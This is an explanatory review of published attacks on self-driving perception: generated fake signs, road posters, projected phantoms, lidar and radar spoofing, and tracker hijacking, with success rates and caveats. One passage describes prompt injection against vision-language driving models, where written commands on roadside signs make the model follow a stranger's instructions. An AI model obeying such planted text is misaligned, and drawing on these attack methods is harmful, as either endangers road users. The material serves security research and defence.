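The researchers also asked 82 people whether a selection of the pictures contained a stop sign. For DeepFloyd IF signs with the wrong text, 7% of the answers were yes. But only 65% were yes for photographs of real stop signs, so some participants may have been careless or interpreted the question too strictly. The share of people who would mistake the generated pictures for stop signs is therefore probably higher than 7%.

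For the road test, Sato and colleagues printed 11 pictures on ordinary paper, taped the sheets together and showed them to the windscreen cameras of a Tesla Model 3. Eight of the 11 appeared on the driver's display as stop signs, although the team had not adapted the pictures to Tesla's software. Some of the pictures were blue, purple or green, or had the wrong shape, so the result is hard to explain as a reasonable reading of slightly odd signs.

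The 73% success rate comes from 11 pictures that the researchers chose because they scored highly on other detectors, especially YOLOv5, so a random sample would have done much worse. The pictures also worked less reliably at other distances, and the researchers concluded that the attack might not be an immediate threat to a fast-moving car. The test shows that a production system can report a stop sign that most people would not recognise as one, but not that the car would brake for it. *MAGIC* (2024), a follow-up project, started because its researchers ran into practical obstacles when they tried to use such pictures in the real world.

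It is less clear why the pictures work. Sato and colleagues think that image models reproduce "non-robust features", regularities in the pixels that help networks recognise an object but mean nothing to people. To test this, they compared an ordinary classifier with one trained to rely less on such features. Both were right 93% of the time on stop signs drawn from a normal description. On those with all four changes, the ordinary classifier still answered "stop sign" 78% of the time, and the specially trained one did so 61% of the time. The difference fits their explanation, but 61% is still high, so non-robust features of the kind this training removes can't be the only cause.

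They also considered whether the image models and detectors had simply learned from the same photographs. In small experiments on digits, clothes and simple photographs, classifiers trained on different data from the image model did at most a few percentage points worse on generated pictures than those trained on the same data. These image sets are far simpler than street scenes, but the result makes shared training data a less likely cause.

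### Adding a search to the generated pictures

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* combines the image model with the kind of optimisation that the earlier attacks used. Its method, DiffSign, generates a picture from a description, such as a stop sign with a ghost painted on it. A program runs the picture through the YOLOv5 detector, adjusts the random noise from which the image model started, and repeats the process until YOLOv5 detects the sign.

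The program tries to make two numbers small. One is the detection loss, which is the average, over the boxes that best overlap the picture, of

(max(0, T − c))²

where T is the detector's threshold and c is a box's score for the chosen sign. With a threshold of 0.5, a box that scores 0.3 adds 0.04 to the total before averaging, and a box that scores 0.5 or more adds nothing. The program therefore stops pushing once a box would pass the threshold, which leaves it free to work on the picture's appearance.

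The other number uses CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text, to measure how poorly the picture matches the ghost part of the description. Without this term, the attack worked about as well on the detector, but the word STOP often appeared in the picture. Without the detection loss, the success rate fell below 1%.

People rely on the word STOP much more than the detector does. In a separate test, the researchers removed one feature at a time from the description and asked 100 people whether they saw a stop sign. With the text gone, people recognised a stop sign in only 19% of the pictures, while the detector reported one in 82%. When the octagonal shape was removed instead, the figures were 35% for people and 62% for the detector. An attacker can exploit this gap by removing the text and keeping the features the detector relies on.

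The researchers tested DiffSign in four settings, and the results mean different things. In one setting, they digitally pasted its false stop sign into pictures, as they had with Zhao's, and eight detectors reported a stop sign in 82.7% of cases on average. The lowest rate was 42%, for DETR.

They then filmed printed posters outdoors from up to 30 metres away, using a camera with the same settings as those in the Apollo driving platform, and ran the video through YOLOv5. It detected the false sign in 83.3% of frames across two signs and three kinds of light. The rate for the speed limit sign was at least 96% in all conditions, but the rate for the stop sign fell from 85.4% in sunshine to 47.8% at night. Other detectors, tested in sunshine and from straight ahead, detected the false stop sign in 64 to 100% of frames. The rate was lowest for YOLOv4, which detected the sign in every frame within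 10 metres but in only 17% of frames between 25 and 30 metres.

The live test used production cars from two leading brands that the paper does not name. On a sunny afternoon, the researchers drove each car past a poster ten times for every combination of sign and position while a passenger watched the display. After each pass, they moved the car away until its system no longer retained the sign, to avoid counting one detection twice. The display showed the false sign, either a 5 km/h limit or a warning about children crossing, in 97% of passes. Older patterns have had much lower success rates on commercial cars, including the patterns that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested on four sign-recognition systems.

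Displaying a sign on the dashboard does not slow the car, however, and the paper reports no braking in either car. The researchers tested braking only in a simulator, where a car stopped for DiffSign's false stop sign in all ten runs and for none of the older patterns. They attribute the older patterns' failure to their shorter range, which left the simulated car too little time to react. In filmed tests with YOLOv3, DiffSign's pattern worked from about 30 metres, but Zhao's worked only from about 15.

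There is good evidence that generated patterns can put a false sign on a production car's display, and that a simulated car would stop for one. None of these experiments showed both in the same car. People can also see the pattern, and only 41% of the 121 people in the user study thought it looked like something they might come across in daily life.

### False lanes

A false lane marking can make a car steer into the wrong lane. Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, demonstrated this in 2019 in *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*. The researchers put three small stickers on the road at an intersection. A Tesla Model S using its driver-assistance system to steer mistook them for a lane line and followed it into the oncoming lane. Tesla said this was not a realistic concern because a driver can take over at any time.

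This demonstration used one car and included no success rate, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. It went further than the sign tests on production cars because the car acted on the false report.

False lanes are also harder to rule out with a second sensor. Lidar can detect that a pedestrian on a poster is flat, but real lane lines are flat too. Gupta and Passerone describe a later attack on lane centring that uses a printed pattern resembling dirt on the road. The pattern shifts the detected lane to the left, and the car follows it.

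### Posters that look like road and read as vehicles

Flat prints can imitate stop signs and lane lines, which are also flat, but they can create false vehicles too. Wang, He and colleagues used a poster lying on the road to make 3D detectors, which estimate each object's position in space from camera images, report a vehicle that wasn't there.

An earlier poster by some of the same researchers, AdvPoster, already did this well, but it looked so strange that any driver would notice it. Their new method, AdvRoad, trains an image generator against two other networks. One learns to distinguish the generator's posters from more than 2,000 drone photographs of real road surface, which pushes the generator to make posters that look like tarmac. The other is the 3D detector, which the generator is trained to make report a vehicle. A second stage then searches the posters that the generator can produce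 for one that works especially well in a particular scene.

The researchers tested the method on nuScenes, a public collection of driving images. They digitally placed 2-by-4-metre posters between 7 and 10 metres from the car, made 2,000 attempts per detector, and counted an attempt as successful if the detector reported an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre. The table shows the success rates for these posters, for a random poster, and for a photograph of a real vehicle laid flat on the road.

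| 3D detector | No poster | Random poster | Photo of a vehicle | AdvRoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet50 | 1.5% | 8.0% | 30.4% | 62.6% |
| BEVDet, Swin | 1.2% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 60.2% |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet50 | 1.2% | 3.4% | 45.1% | 49.1% |
| BEVDet4D, Swin | 1.2% | 1.4% | 23.4% | 39.1% |
| BEVFormer, ResNet50 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% |
| BEVFormer, Swin | 1.5% | 1.5% | 20.9% | 37.3% |

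The photographs may be the most worrying result, because they took no optimisation and did almost as well as AdvRoad on one detector. AdvRoad's advantage is that people are less likely to notice it, but it succeeded less often than the conspicuous AdvPoster, which worked 83 to 93% of the time on the same detectors.

The AdvRoad tests were set up in ways that make the attack look more successful than it would be on a road. The detectors reported anything that scored above 0.1, a very low threshold. The second stage also tailored the poster to each scene, so an attacker would need a picture of the scene as the car's camera would record it. Without that stage, the success rate against the first detector in the table fell from 62.6% to 23.4%.

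The posters also worked poorly on detectors they weren't made for. The researchers picked the ten most effective of 500 posters made for one detector and tried them on the others. Within the BEVDet family, at least 8.5% of attempts succeeded. Posters made for BEVFormer succeeded in as few as 2.4% of attempts on a BEVDet model, hardly more than the rate with no poster.

For a physical test, the researchers printed a poster on banner fabric and laid it in front of a camera platform they had built. The poster produced a false object in 170 of 344 attempts in sunlight (49%), 78 of 276 in shade (28%) and 57 of 292 indoors (20%). Wrinkling the poster or covering part of it made less difference than the light did. The success rate was 40% when it was wrinkled and 44% when it was partly covered. A pattern that imitates tarmac depends on subtle colours, which shade and cheap printing easily spoil.

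The researchers had trained the detector themselves for this camera and could use it to design the poster, so this was a white-box test. The platform had no planner or brakes, and they used its lidar only to label the training data. A lidar used for detection would have measured flat road where the camera-based detector reported a vehicle. The result is therefore most relevant to cars that rely on cameras alone, but nobody has yet demonstrated it on such a car.

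After the researchers fine-tuned the detectors on pictures containing the posters, AdvPoster's success rate fell below 2%, but AdvRoad still succeeded about 20% of the time. A detector can learn to ignore AdvPoster because it is a single picture, whereas AdvRoad can keep generating new ones, much as evolutionary algorithms kept producing new fooling images in 2014 after each round of retraining.

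In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) create a false vehicle by stretching a picture of a car across the road so that it looks upright from one viewpoint, as pavement artists do. In the CARLA driving simulator, at speeds from 20 to 50 mph, the illusion began to fool the detector from about 10 metres away and was fooling it in every frame before the approaching car came within 7 metres. The researchers designed the illusion using YOLOv2, but it also fooled four other detectors, although it fooled RetinaNet reliably only at 6 metres.

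They did not paint an illusion on a real road, and their formulas suggest why that would be difficult. If the camera is at height H and the painting should look like an upright object of height h and width w from distance d, it has to be d × h ÷ (H − h) long and w × H ÷ (H − h) wide at the far end. For example, a camera might be 1.5 metres above the road and 8 metres from an illusion 1.8 metres wide. To look 1 metre tall, the painting must be 16 metres long and 5.4 metres wide at the far end, which is wider than most lanes. To look 1.4 metres tall, it must be 112 metres long. A picture on the ground can never look taller than the camera's height, so it cannot convincingly show a full-size van.

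The short range also limits the attack. At 40 mph, a car covers 8 metres in about 0.45 seconds, or 13 frames at 30 frames a second. That is enough for a tracker that requires six detections in a row, but the car has little time to brake before it drives over the painting.

### Driving models without a list of objects

All these attacks target a detector that reports separate objects. Some newer driving systems use an end-to-end model, a single network that turns camera images directly into a path or steering commands. Such a model may never report a vehicle or a sign, so there may be no false positive to count. An attacker can use nearly the same objective, with a path instead of the false object as y*, but researchers must then measure how far the car strays from the path it would otherwise have taken. Success rates against detectors are weak evidence of how far it will stray, because a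 pattern can raise a detector's score without changing where an end-to-end model steers.

Vision-language models can also be used for driving, and because they can read, they are open to a simpler attack. In *CHAI*, Burbano and colleagues (2025) put written commands on signs in the camera's view and used a program to search for the wording and appearance that a model was most likely to follow. They tested the signs on models for drone control and simulated driving, and on a small robotic vehicle. The models often followed the signs, and the attack worked better than earlier ones with the same aim.

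Unlike a false stop sign, this sign is there and the model reads it correctly, but the model treats a stranger's words as an instruction. A higher confidence threshold would not help, and neither would lidar, which would only confirm that the sign exists. The car also cannot ignore all written text, because it has to obey road workers' temporary signs. It needs a way to determine who put the sign there and whether they have the authority to direct traffic.

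## Projected images, billboards and false lidar and radar returns

A projected picture can disappear within half a second, whereas a poster stays up until somebody takes it down. People cannot see the infrared light or radio waves that put false objects into lidar or radar data. The false printed signs in the tests on production cars appeared on the dashboard display, but pictures projected or shown on a screen have made a Tesla brake.

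### Phantoms in front of a Tesla and a Mobileye

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, tested two driver-assistance products, Tesla's Autopilot and the Mobileye 630. They tested Autopilot in a Model X, on two generations of Tesla's onboard computer, HW 2.5 and HW 3. The Mobileye 630 is a camera unit that warns the driver.

The researchers used ordinary pictures of people, cars and signs, with no pattern computed to raise a detector's score. Human drivers also recognise the person in such a picture, but they can usually tell that it is a picture. The researchers call the picture a phantom when a car treats it as a real object. They blame this mistake on the training data, which contained real pedestrians and signs but no projections labelled as fake. A higher threshold would do little against phantoms, because a good picture of a pedestrian has all the visual features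 that give a real pedestrian a high score.

For the first braking test, the researchers projected a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove the HW 2.5 Tesla towards it with the cruise control set at 18 mph. The dashboard showed a pedestrian, and the car automatically braked to 14 mph. The researchers think an attacker might mount the projector on a drone, but flight rules prevented them from trying this. Vumetric's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images* (2020) describes another test, in which they projected false lane lines and the Tesla veered towards the oncoming lane. The Mobileye issued a false notification for a projected road sign.

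They then measured how briefly a phantom could appear and still be detected. A projector running at 24 frames a second showed a stop sign on a white screen 2 metres in front of the Tesla. In the first of 24 videos, the sign was visible for one frame at a time, in the second for two frames, and so on up to a full second. The Tesla detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames. The Mobileye needed only about an eighth of a second, according to Schneier on Security's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020). The project's web page gives 125 milliseconds for the Tesla, probably by mistake, since this matches the Mobileye figure and contradicts the measured 416 milliseconds.

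These results are for a large, clear sign directly ahead of the camera. On the road, the car is also moving. At 60 mph it travels about 11 metres in 416 milliseconds, so a phantom that appears too late or at the wrong angle may be out of view before the car responds.

For the billboard test, the researchers downloaded a McDonald's advertisement and edited it so that a stop sign appeared in the upper left corner for half a second. They played it on a 42-inch television in the middle of a closed campus road and engaged Autopilot on the HW 3 Tesla. When the sign appeared, the car stopped in the road. The Independent reported that the car was running the latest version of Autopilot at the time. A sign hidden in an advertisement also made the Mobileye issue a false notification.

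Half a second is long enough for a driver watching the advertisement to see the sign, so the trick depends on the driver looking elsewhere. The setup also favoured the attack, because the Tesla drove straight at the screen. A real billboard is larger but stands to one side and is usually further away. The driving tests were single demonstrations at low speed, so they do not give a success rate or a maximum distance.

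Vumetric reports that Tesla would not comment on the findings because some of the research had used an experimental stop-sign feature and so had changed the car's configuration. Tesla replied in February 2020, several months before the billboard test became public. Its objection has some merit for stop signs, since an unfinished feature may respond differently from the released one, but it does not explain why the car braked for a projected pedestrian.

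Both computers are now old, and Tesla's software has changed a great deal since 2020, so the tests do not establish how a current Tesla would respond.

### Why radar did not rule out the phantom

The Model X that braked for a projected pedestrian had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras. The projection was only light on the tarmac, so the radar and ultrasonic sensors had nothing solid to detect. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy, responding to a visual detection even when the other sensors find nothing. They could not inspect the software to confirm this, but such a policy would be reasonable.

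As with the poster at the bus shelter, a car that required its sensors to agree would miss more real people. If its radar missed one pedestrian in ten because the human body reflects radio waves weakly, the car would ignore one in ten of the pedestrians its camera detects. Braking when only the camera detects someone protects those pedestrians, but it also makes the car brake for a phantom.

When the stop sign was displayed on a television, data from the other sensors could not contradict the camera's. Televisions and stop signs are both solid objects with flat fronts, and only a camera can distinguish what is on the surface.

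### What a phantom costs an attacker

Nassi and colleagues say the equipment costs a few hundred dollars and the attacker needs no special expertise or knowledge of the car's network. They also note that a phantom leaves no physical evidence at the scene, although a car that stores its camera images would have a record of it.

A projector is the harder of the two to use. It needs a dark street and a smooth surface in the car's path, because sunlight and headlights wash out the picture and bricks or leaves distort it. The attacker also has to place the projector, or a drone carrying it, within sight of the road.

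A digital billboard works in daylight, and an attacker does not have to aim it because it is visible to every passing car. However, someone has to break into the billboard's computer first, which weakens the claim that no expertise is needed. The Independent mentions one such break-in, in which a road sign in California displayed an insult about Donald Trump in 2017. The Vumetric report says that, as of early 2020, the researchers knew of no phantom attacks outside their own experiments.

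### How a laser pulse becomes a false point

A car with lidar could detect that a projected pedestrian has no depth. But lidar cannot always distinguish an echo of its own pulse from a pulse that someone else sent.

A lidar fires each pulse in a known direction and calculates the distance from the echo's travel time:

d = c × t ÷ 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between firing and echo. The division by two is there because the light travels out and back. An echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds, for example, means that there is an object 30 metres away. The lidar repeats this in thousands of directions and combines the results into a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of dots.

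If a strong pulse from an attacker's laser arrives 67 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar records a point 10 metres away, even if nothing is there. The false point lies in whichever direction the lidar was measuring at that moment, and the attacker controls only its distance. To fake the back of a car, the attacker has to send a correctly timed pulse to the sensor for each of hundreds or thousands of measurements. An error of one nanosecond moves a point by 15 centimetres.

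The earliest attack, by Petit and colleagues in 2015, recorded the lidar's pulses and sent them back. A replayed pulse always arrives late, so the false points appeared farther from the car than the attacker's device. This is of little use on a road, where the car would have to stop for the device anyway. In 2017, Shin and colleagues predicted the lidar's next pulse, which made it possible to place false points closer to the car than the attacker is. Older lidars scan in a fixed order, so equipment that detects one pulse can calculate when the next ones will come and send false returns early.

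### From sixty points to six thousand

Shin's team could place only about ten false points. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, placed 60, but a real vehicle just ahead of the lidar produces around 2,000. They made up for the shortage by exploiting the neural network that interprets the points. A program searched for an arrangement of points that the Apollo driving platform would report as an obstacle, accounting for the processing Apollo does before and after the network runs. The false obstacle appeared 2 to 8 metres ahead, according to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021). *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) gives the claimed success rate as 75%.

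That search required full knowledge of the network. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that needs no such knowledge and uses up to 200 false points. A detector has to recognise cars that are far away or mostly hidden behind others, even though such cars return few points. The researchers placed similarly sparse patterns close to the lidar, and the detector reported a vehicle there.

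Both attacks assumed that an attacker could put each point exactly where the plan required, but neither team had properly demonstrated this. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, measured how well it could be done, using a device with a better lens and electronics. They could inject more than 6,000 points over more than 80 degrees of the lidar's view, at distances of up to 10 metres. Earlier researchers had found that daylight weakened the attack, but with the better lens it worked as well outdoors as indoors.

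Points in the false shapes strayed by about 10 centimetres within a frame, and each whole shape jumped by about 35 centimetres from one frame to the next. The team still produced point clouds recognisable as a car and a person. With 6,000 points, an attacker can copy the surface of a real vehicle and no longer needs to find a weakness in the network. Having that many points also undermines defences that look for unnaturally sparse patterns.

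### Which lidar features stop false objects

Nearly all the earlier work, and the precise shapes just described, involved one lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. When Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tried to inject points into six other models, they could not choose the shape the points formed on any of them.

| Lidar | Relevant feature | False points injected | Attacker could choose the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
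| Velodyne VLP-16 (2016) | None | 6,523 | Yes |
| Velodyne VLP-32c (2017) | Fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | No |
| Ouster OS1-32 (2019) | Random timing | 28 | No |
| Intel Realsense L515 (2019) | Random timing | 321 | No |
| Livox Horizon (2020) | Random timing | 19,182 | No |
| Robosense Helios (2021) | Random timing | 3,203 | No |
| Hesai XT32 (2020) | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | No |

The number of false points can be misleading. The Horizon recorded the most, but they were scattered so widely that the noise hid the shape of the laboratory. The OS1-32's count was low partly because the team had no laser that matched its unusual wavelength.

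Random timing gives the best protection against false objects. The lidar varies the pause between its pulses, so an attacker cannot predict the next one, and each false point lands at a partly random distance. The error was typically 1.5 metres on the Helios and could reach 45 metres on the Horizon. Manufacturers introduced the feature to keep lidars on nearby cars from interfering with one another, rather than to stop attacks.

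The team tested whether detectors would still report a vehicle by simulating one at distances of up to 14 metres and displacing its points by the errors they had measured. Without random timing, five detector designs, all trained on the same driving data, reported the vehicle in 80 to 100% of cases. With random timing, the detectors' averages fell to between 16 and 34%. The test counted any overlap with the intended position as a success, which favoured the attacker.

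The choice of training data made a larger difference than the choice of detector. The PointPillars detector reported the scattered vehicle in 10% of cases when trained on Apollo's data, 16% with Waymo's, 90% with Lyft's and 100% with nuScenes data. The Lyft and nuScenes versions would report a vehicle from as few as ten points. Such sensitivity may help a detector find distant cars, but it also means that an attacker needs little control over the shape the points form. Random timing is therefore a strong defence only if the detector does not report vehicles from so few points.

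Pulse fingerprinting was weaker. The XT32 sends its pulses in pairs and appears to use the gap between the two as a signature. Some of the attacker's random pulses happened to have the right gap, which let in 113 points. To estimate the effect on a detector, the researchers thinned a simulated vehicle to 100 randomly chosen points. The attack's success rate fell by only about 3% on average, and it fell substantially only when ten points were left. The simulation assumed that the remaining points were all in the right place, which favours the attacker. A more complicated signature would be harder to match, but would need more pulses and therefore more laser power, which could damage people's eyes.

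If a lidar fires several lasers at once, an attacker can still add false points but cannot form detailed shapes, because each false pulse creates two or more points at the same distance. On the VLP-32c, false points came in pairs, which would spoil the outline of a pedestrian but might not spoil a flat wall.

Pulse fingerprinting protects better than random timing against attacks that hide real objects. The same researchers made five real cars disappear from Apollo's detector by sending a rapid stream of pulses that did not need to be synchronised with the lidar. In their simulations, the XT32's fingerprinting cut this attack's success rate by 63% on average, compared with 35% for the Helios, which uses random timing. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) still calls existing countermeasures to this attack insufficient.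 It may therefore be hard to make a lidar with random timing report convincing false objects, but still possible to make it miss real ones.

### Aiming at a moving car

For years, these attacks were largely confined to laboratory-like conditions because they were hard to aim. Earlier teams worked at distances of 1 to 15 metres, most of them with a stationary lidar. *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes one exception, a 2023 experiment called PLA-LiDAR, in which the attackers aimed by hand from a moving vehicle. The target drove at a similar speed, so it hardly moved relative to them.

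Hitting the lidar of an approaching car from the roadside is much harder. At 100 metres, an aiming error of a twentieth of a degree moves the beam by almost 9 centimetres, which can be enough to miss the lidar. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented a motorised system that finds a lidar by the infrared light it emits and follows it automatically. The system could follow a car travelling at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. Earlier teams had used ordinary camera tracking, which located the lidar only within about 5 metres.

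The researchers placed the device 2 metres from the lane on a private test road and tried to create a false wall in front of an approaching car with a VLP-32c on its roof. At 60 km/h, the attack injected an average of 248 points when the car was 50 to 60 metres from the wall, and 1,016 when it was 20 to 30 metres away. At 25 metres, the false points were spread about 4.5 metres across, wider than a normal lane. The paper gives the braking distance at 60 km/h as 20 metres, excluding reaction time, so a car that responded to the wall would have to brake hard.

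A person was driving that car, however, so the experiment measured false lidar data but did not test automatic braking. To test braking, the researchers used PIXKIT, a small research vehicle with the same lidar, controlled by the open-source driving software Autoware. It approached the false wall at 15 km/h, the highest speed they could test at the site, and stayed stopped while the attack continued. The researchers say this was the first lidar spoofing attack on a vehicle while driving software was controlling it.

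The software on this vehicle found obstacles in the lidar data by grouping neighbouring points and treating each group as an object. It did not use a neural network for this, so there was no confidence score for an attacker to raise, and better training would not have prevented the error. False sensor measurements can therefore stop a car without exploiting the weaknesses of neural networks, which first raised concern about false positives.

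The tests were limited to a straight, flat road, and the researchers knew the lidar's height, so the device, which they describe as costly, only had to turn from side to side. They used an old lidar for the false wall because one with random timing would have defeated the attack, although hiding a pedestrian also worked on newer models. Before publishing, they informed companies that use lidar in automated cars, and they acknowledge that vehicles such as Waymo's may have countermeasures. They did not test a production vehicle, so the results show a serious risk for cars with old lidars but do not show that a robotaxi would stop.

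Aiming is possible with the 2025 system, but not easy. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) still describes spoofing as hard to sustain against moving vehicles because it requires precise aim and timing. It examines a way around both requirements, in which malicious software hidden inside the lidar waits for a signal from the attacker. The attacker then doesn't need to keep a laser on the car, but someone must first install the software in the sensor.

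*PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) attacks lidar with electromagnetic interference instead of a laser. The interference acts on the lidar's internal circuits, including those that receive the echoes and steer the beam. This suggests that protecting the optical signal alone will not be enough.

False lidar points can also mislead a car without forming an object. Many driverless cars estimate their position by matching each lidar scan with earlier ones. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, injected points that disrupted this matching, and the vehicle's position estimate drifted even in surroundings with plenty of real landmarks. A check for false vehicles and pedestrians would not necessarily catch this. The paper proposes comparing the lidar's position estimate with readings from the car's motion sensors, which an outside laser cannot reach.

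The effect of these attacks depends on how much weight the car gives to its lidar. *SoK* (2025), a review that traces sensor attacks through to driving errors, treats several of them as conditional on lidar dominating the combined sensor data. If a car brakes for anything that a single sensor reports, a false wall in the lidar data could stop it, just as a projection fooled the Tesla, which apparently relied on its camera.

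### False objects on radar

Radar attacks do not require a carefully aimed beam of light, since radio waves spread out and a car's radar covers a wide angle. The difficulty is imitating the signal. Most car radars transmit a continuous wave whose frequency rises steadily for a short time, a sweep that engineers call a chirp, and then start again. An echo returns with the frequency that the radar was transmitting a moment earlier. The gap between the two frequencies gives the distance:

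f = S × 2d ÷ c

where f is the frequency gap, S is how fast the frequency rises, d is the distance and c is the speed of light. If the frequency rises by 30 megahertz every microsecond, an object 50 metres away produces a gap of 10 megahertz. The radar finds the object's speed from small changes between successive chirps.

To create a false object at a chosen distance, an attacker has to send a signal that rises at the same rate and arrives with the right gap. The false speed must also match the change in the false distance. If an object appears to approach at 10 metres a second, it should be 1 metre closer after a tenth of a second, and software could reject an object that breaks this rule. Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, built a proof of concept that met this requirement with a single software-defined radio, a general-purpose radio controlled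 by a computer. It faked distance and speed together to match a moving vehicle.

*Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) reports a more realistic test, a radio attack on automotive-grade radars in the 76 to 78 gigahertz range that cars use. The attack created several false moving objects at once and could set the angle at which each appeared, so they did not all have to line up with the transmitter.

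Many radar attacks required the attacker to know the target's settings in advance, such as the slope and timing of its chirps. MadRadar, a system from 2024, removed this requirement. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) explains that MadRadar estimates an unknown radar's settings in real time and can then add false objects, hide real ones or make them appear to move. Keeping the settings secret is therefore weak protection. Unpredictable changes to the settings would be harder to follow if they came faster than the attacker could measure them.

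The survey also describes mmSpoof, which uses an active reflector to send back an altered version of the radar's signal. In tests on commercial car radars in changing surroundings, it reached distances of more than 100 metres. The lidar system of 2025 has a similar range but must keep a narrow beam on a small sensor.

In *Who is in Control?* (2020), researchers added false obstacles to the radar data of an autonomous test vehicle and moved the apparent positions of real ones, which led the vehicle to make dangerous decisions. A production car might respond differently, because its software may not brake for a radar object that its cameras do not detect. The Tesla that braked for the projected pedestrian faced the opposite conflict, in which only the camera detected an obstacle, so its response does not show what it would have done if only the radar had detected one.

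## How a momentary false detection becomes a driving decision

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second gives the detector that many chances to report something that isn't there. Before the car brakes, its software usually has to confirm the object over several frames, follow it with a tracker and determine whether it affects the car's path. Some cars also keep traffic signs in memory after they are out of view. These steps can discard a false object, but they can also preserve one after the detector has stopped reporting it.

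### Confirmation over several frames

The tracker that Jia and colleagues describe accepts an object after six detections in a row, which takes a fifth of a second. Suppose that an appearing attack fools the detector with the same probability in each frame, independently of the other frames. The table shows the results over one second, or 30 frames.

| Chance of fooling a single frame | At least one false detection | Six false detections in a row |
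|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 19% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 99.7% |

Without confirmation, even the weakest of these attacks would almost certainly produce a false object within a second. The six-frame rule nearly eliminates false objects from the weakest attack but barely affects the strongest. The best generated signs, which fooled a detector in more than 90% of filmed frames, would easily pass the rule.

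The rule is less effective against weak attacks than the table suggests, because frames a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical, so successes come in runs. The false speed limit in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* worked well between 10 and 15 metres and almost never beyond 25. At 30 km/h, a car covers the 5 metres where the attack worked well in 0.6 seconds, during which the camera captures 18 frames. The attack could therefore produce six detections in a row even if its average success rate over the whole approach was low.

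Designers could require more than six frames, but the car would then also take longer to respond to a real pedestrian. At 60 mph, a car already travels more than 5 metres in six frames.

### Moving a real object into the car's path

An attacker can avoid the six-frame rule by altering the track of an object that the car has already accepted. Jia and colleagues call this tracker hijacking. In their example, the attacker puts a patch on the back of a parked car. For a frame or so, the patch makes the detector miss the parked car and report a similar box slightly closer to the middle of the road.

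The false box still overlaps the parked car's predicted position, so the tracker treats the box as the same car in a new place. It then updates the car's estimated speed and direction using a Kalman filter, a formula that combines the previous prediction with the new measurement. A sideways jump of 20 centimetres between two frames would mean a speed of 6 metres a second. The filter discounts part of such a jump, but what remains may be enough to turn the car's predicted path towards the road.

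When the patch stops working, the detector finds the parked car in its true place again. By then the track's predicted position may be too far away to match it. If so, the tracker treats the parked car as a new object and keeps the old track, which now shows a vehicle cutting in front. With the recommended settings, that track can last for 60 frames without another detection. Jia and colleagues suggest that the driverless car might make an emergency stop and a driver behind might hit it.

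The tests of the method used 20 driving clips and the YOLOv3 detector. In half of the clips, the attack tried to make a parked vehicle appear to move into the road, and in the other half it tried to make a moving vehicle appear to shift out of the way. Fooling the detector for three consecutive frames succeeded nearly 100% of the time, and fooling it for a single frame succeeded 30 to 50% of the time, depending on the filter's settings. Attacks that only erased the object from the detector's output succeeded at most about 25% of the time unless they lasted at least 60 frames, the length of the tracker's memory.

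That comparison is with hiding attacks, so it does not show how hijacking compares with creating a false object from nothing. The researchers also altered recorded video, chose suitable clips by hand, and counted an attack as successful when the real object no longer matched any existing track. Their tests did not include a planner that could brake. They note that deployed systems often use shorter tracker settings than recommended. Hijacking still worked when the tracker dropped lost objects after five frames, but the false vehicle would then last only a sixth of a second.

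*Adversarial Tracking* (2026) likewise finds that altered camera images can break up the tracks of real objects and create false ones. It argues that researchers should measure how attacks affect tracks as well as detections.

### Thirty attempts on four commercial cars

Attack success rates against a detector poorly predicted success against the sign recognition in cars on sale. Wang and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. To keep the models anonymous, they list five, including one decoy: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

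All the attacks tried to hide real stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from the cars. The researchers chose the three published methods that had already worked on unfamiliar detectors in physical tests. For each sign, they used each method to make one pattern with YOLOv5 and another with Faster R-CNN, giving six patterns per sign. They applied these to the signs without knowing anything about the cars' networks. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both, so there were five pairings of car and sign and 30 combinations to test.

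| Source of the attack | Average success on unfamiliar detectors in the original paper | Successful combinations on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in every run. The method with the best record on unfamiliar detectors was the only one that never worked, even though its inventors had reported success on a production car.

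Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks because nobody had published the code. On the detectors from the original experiments, their versions did about as well as the originals or better, so poor reproduction probably does not explain the failures.

The low speed may explain some of them. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign. At that speed the car has more than 20 seconds to recognise the sign, compared with less than 4 at 30 mph. A hiding attack has to work throughout that time, so these attacks might succeed more often at normal road speeds.

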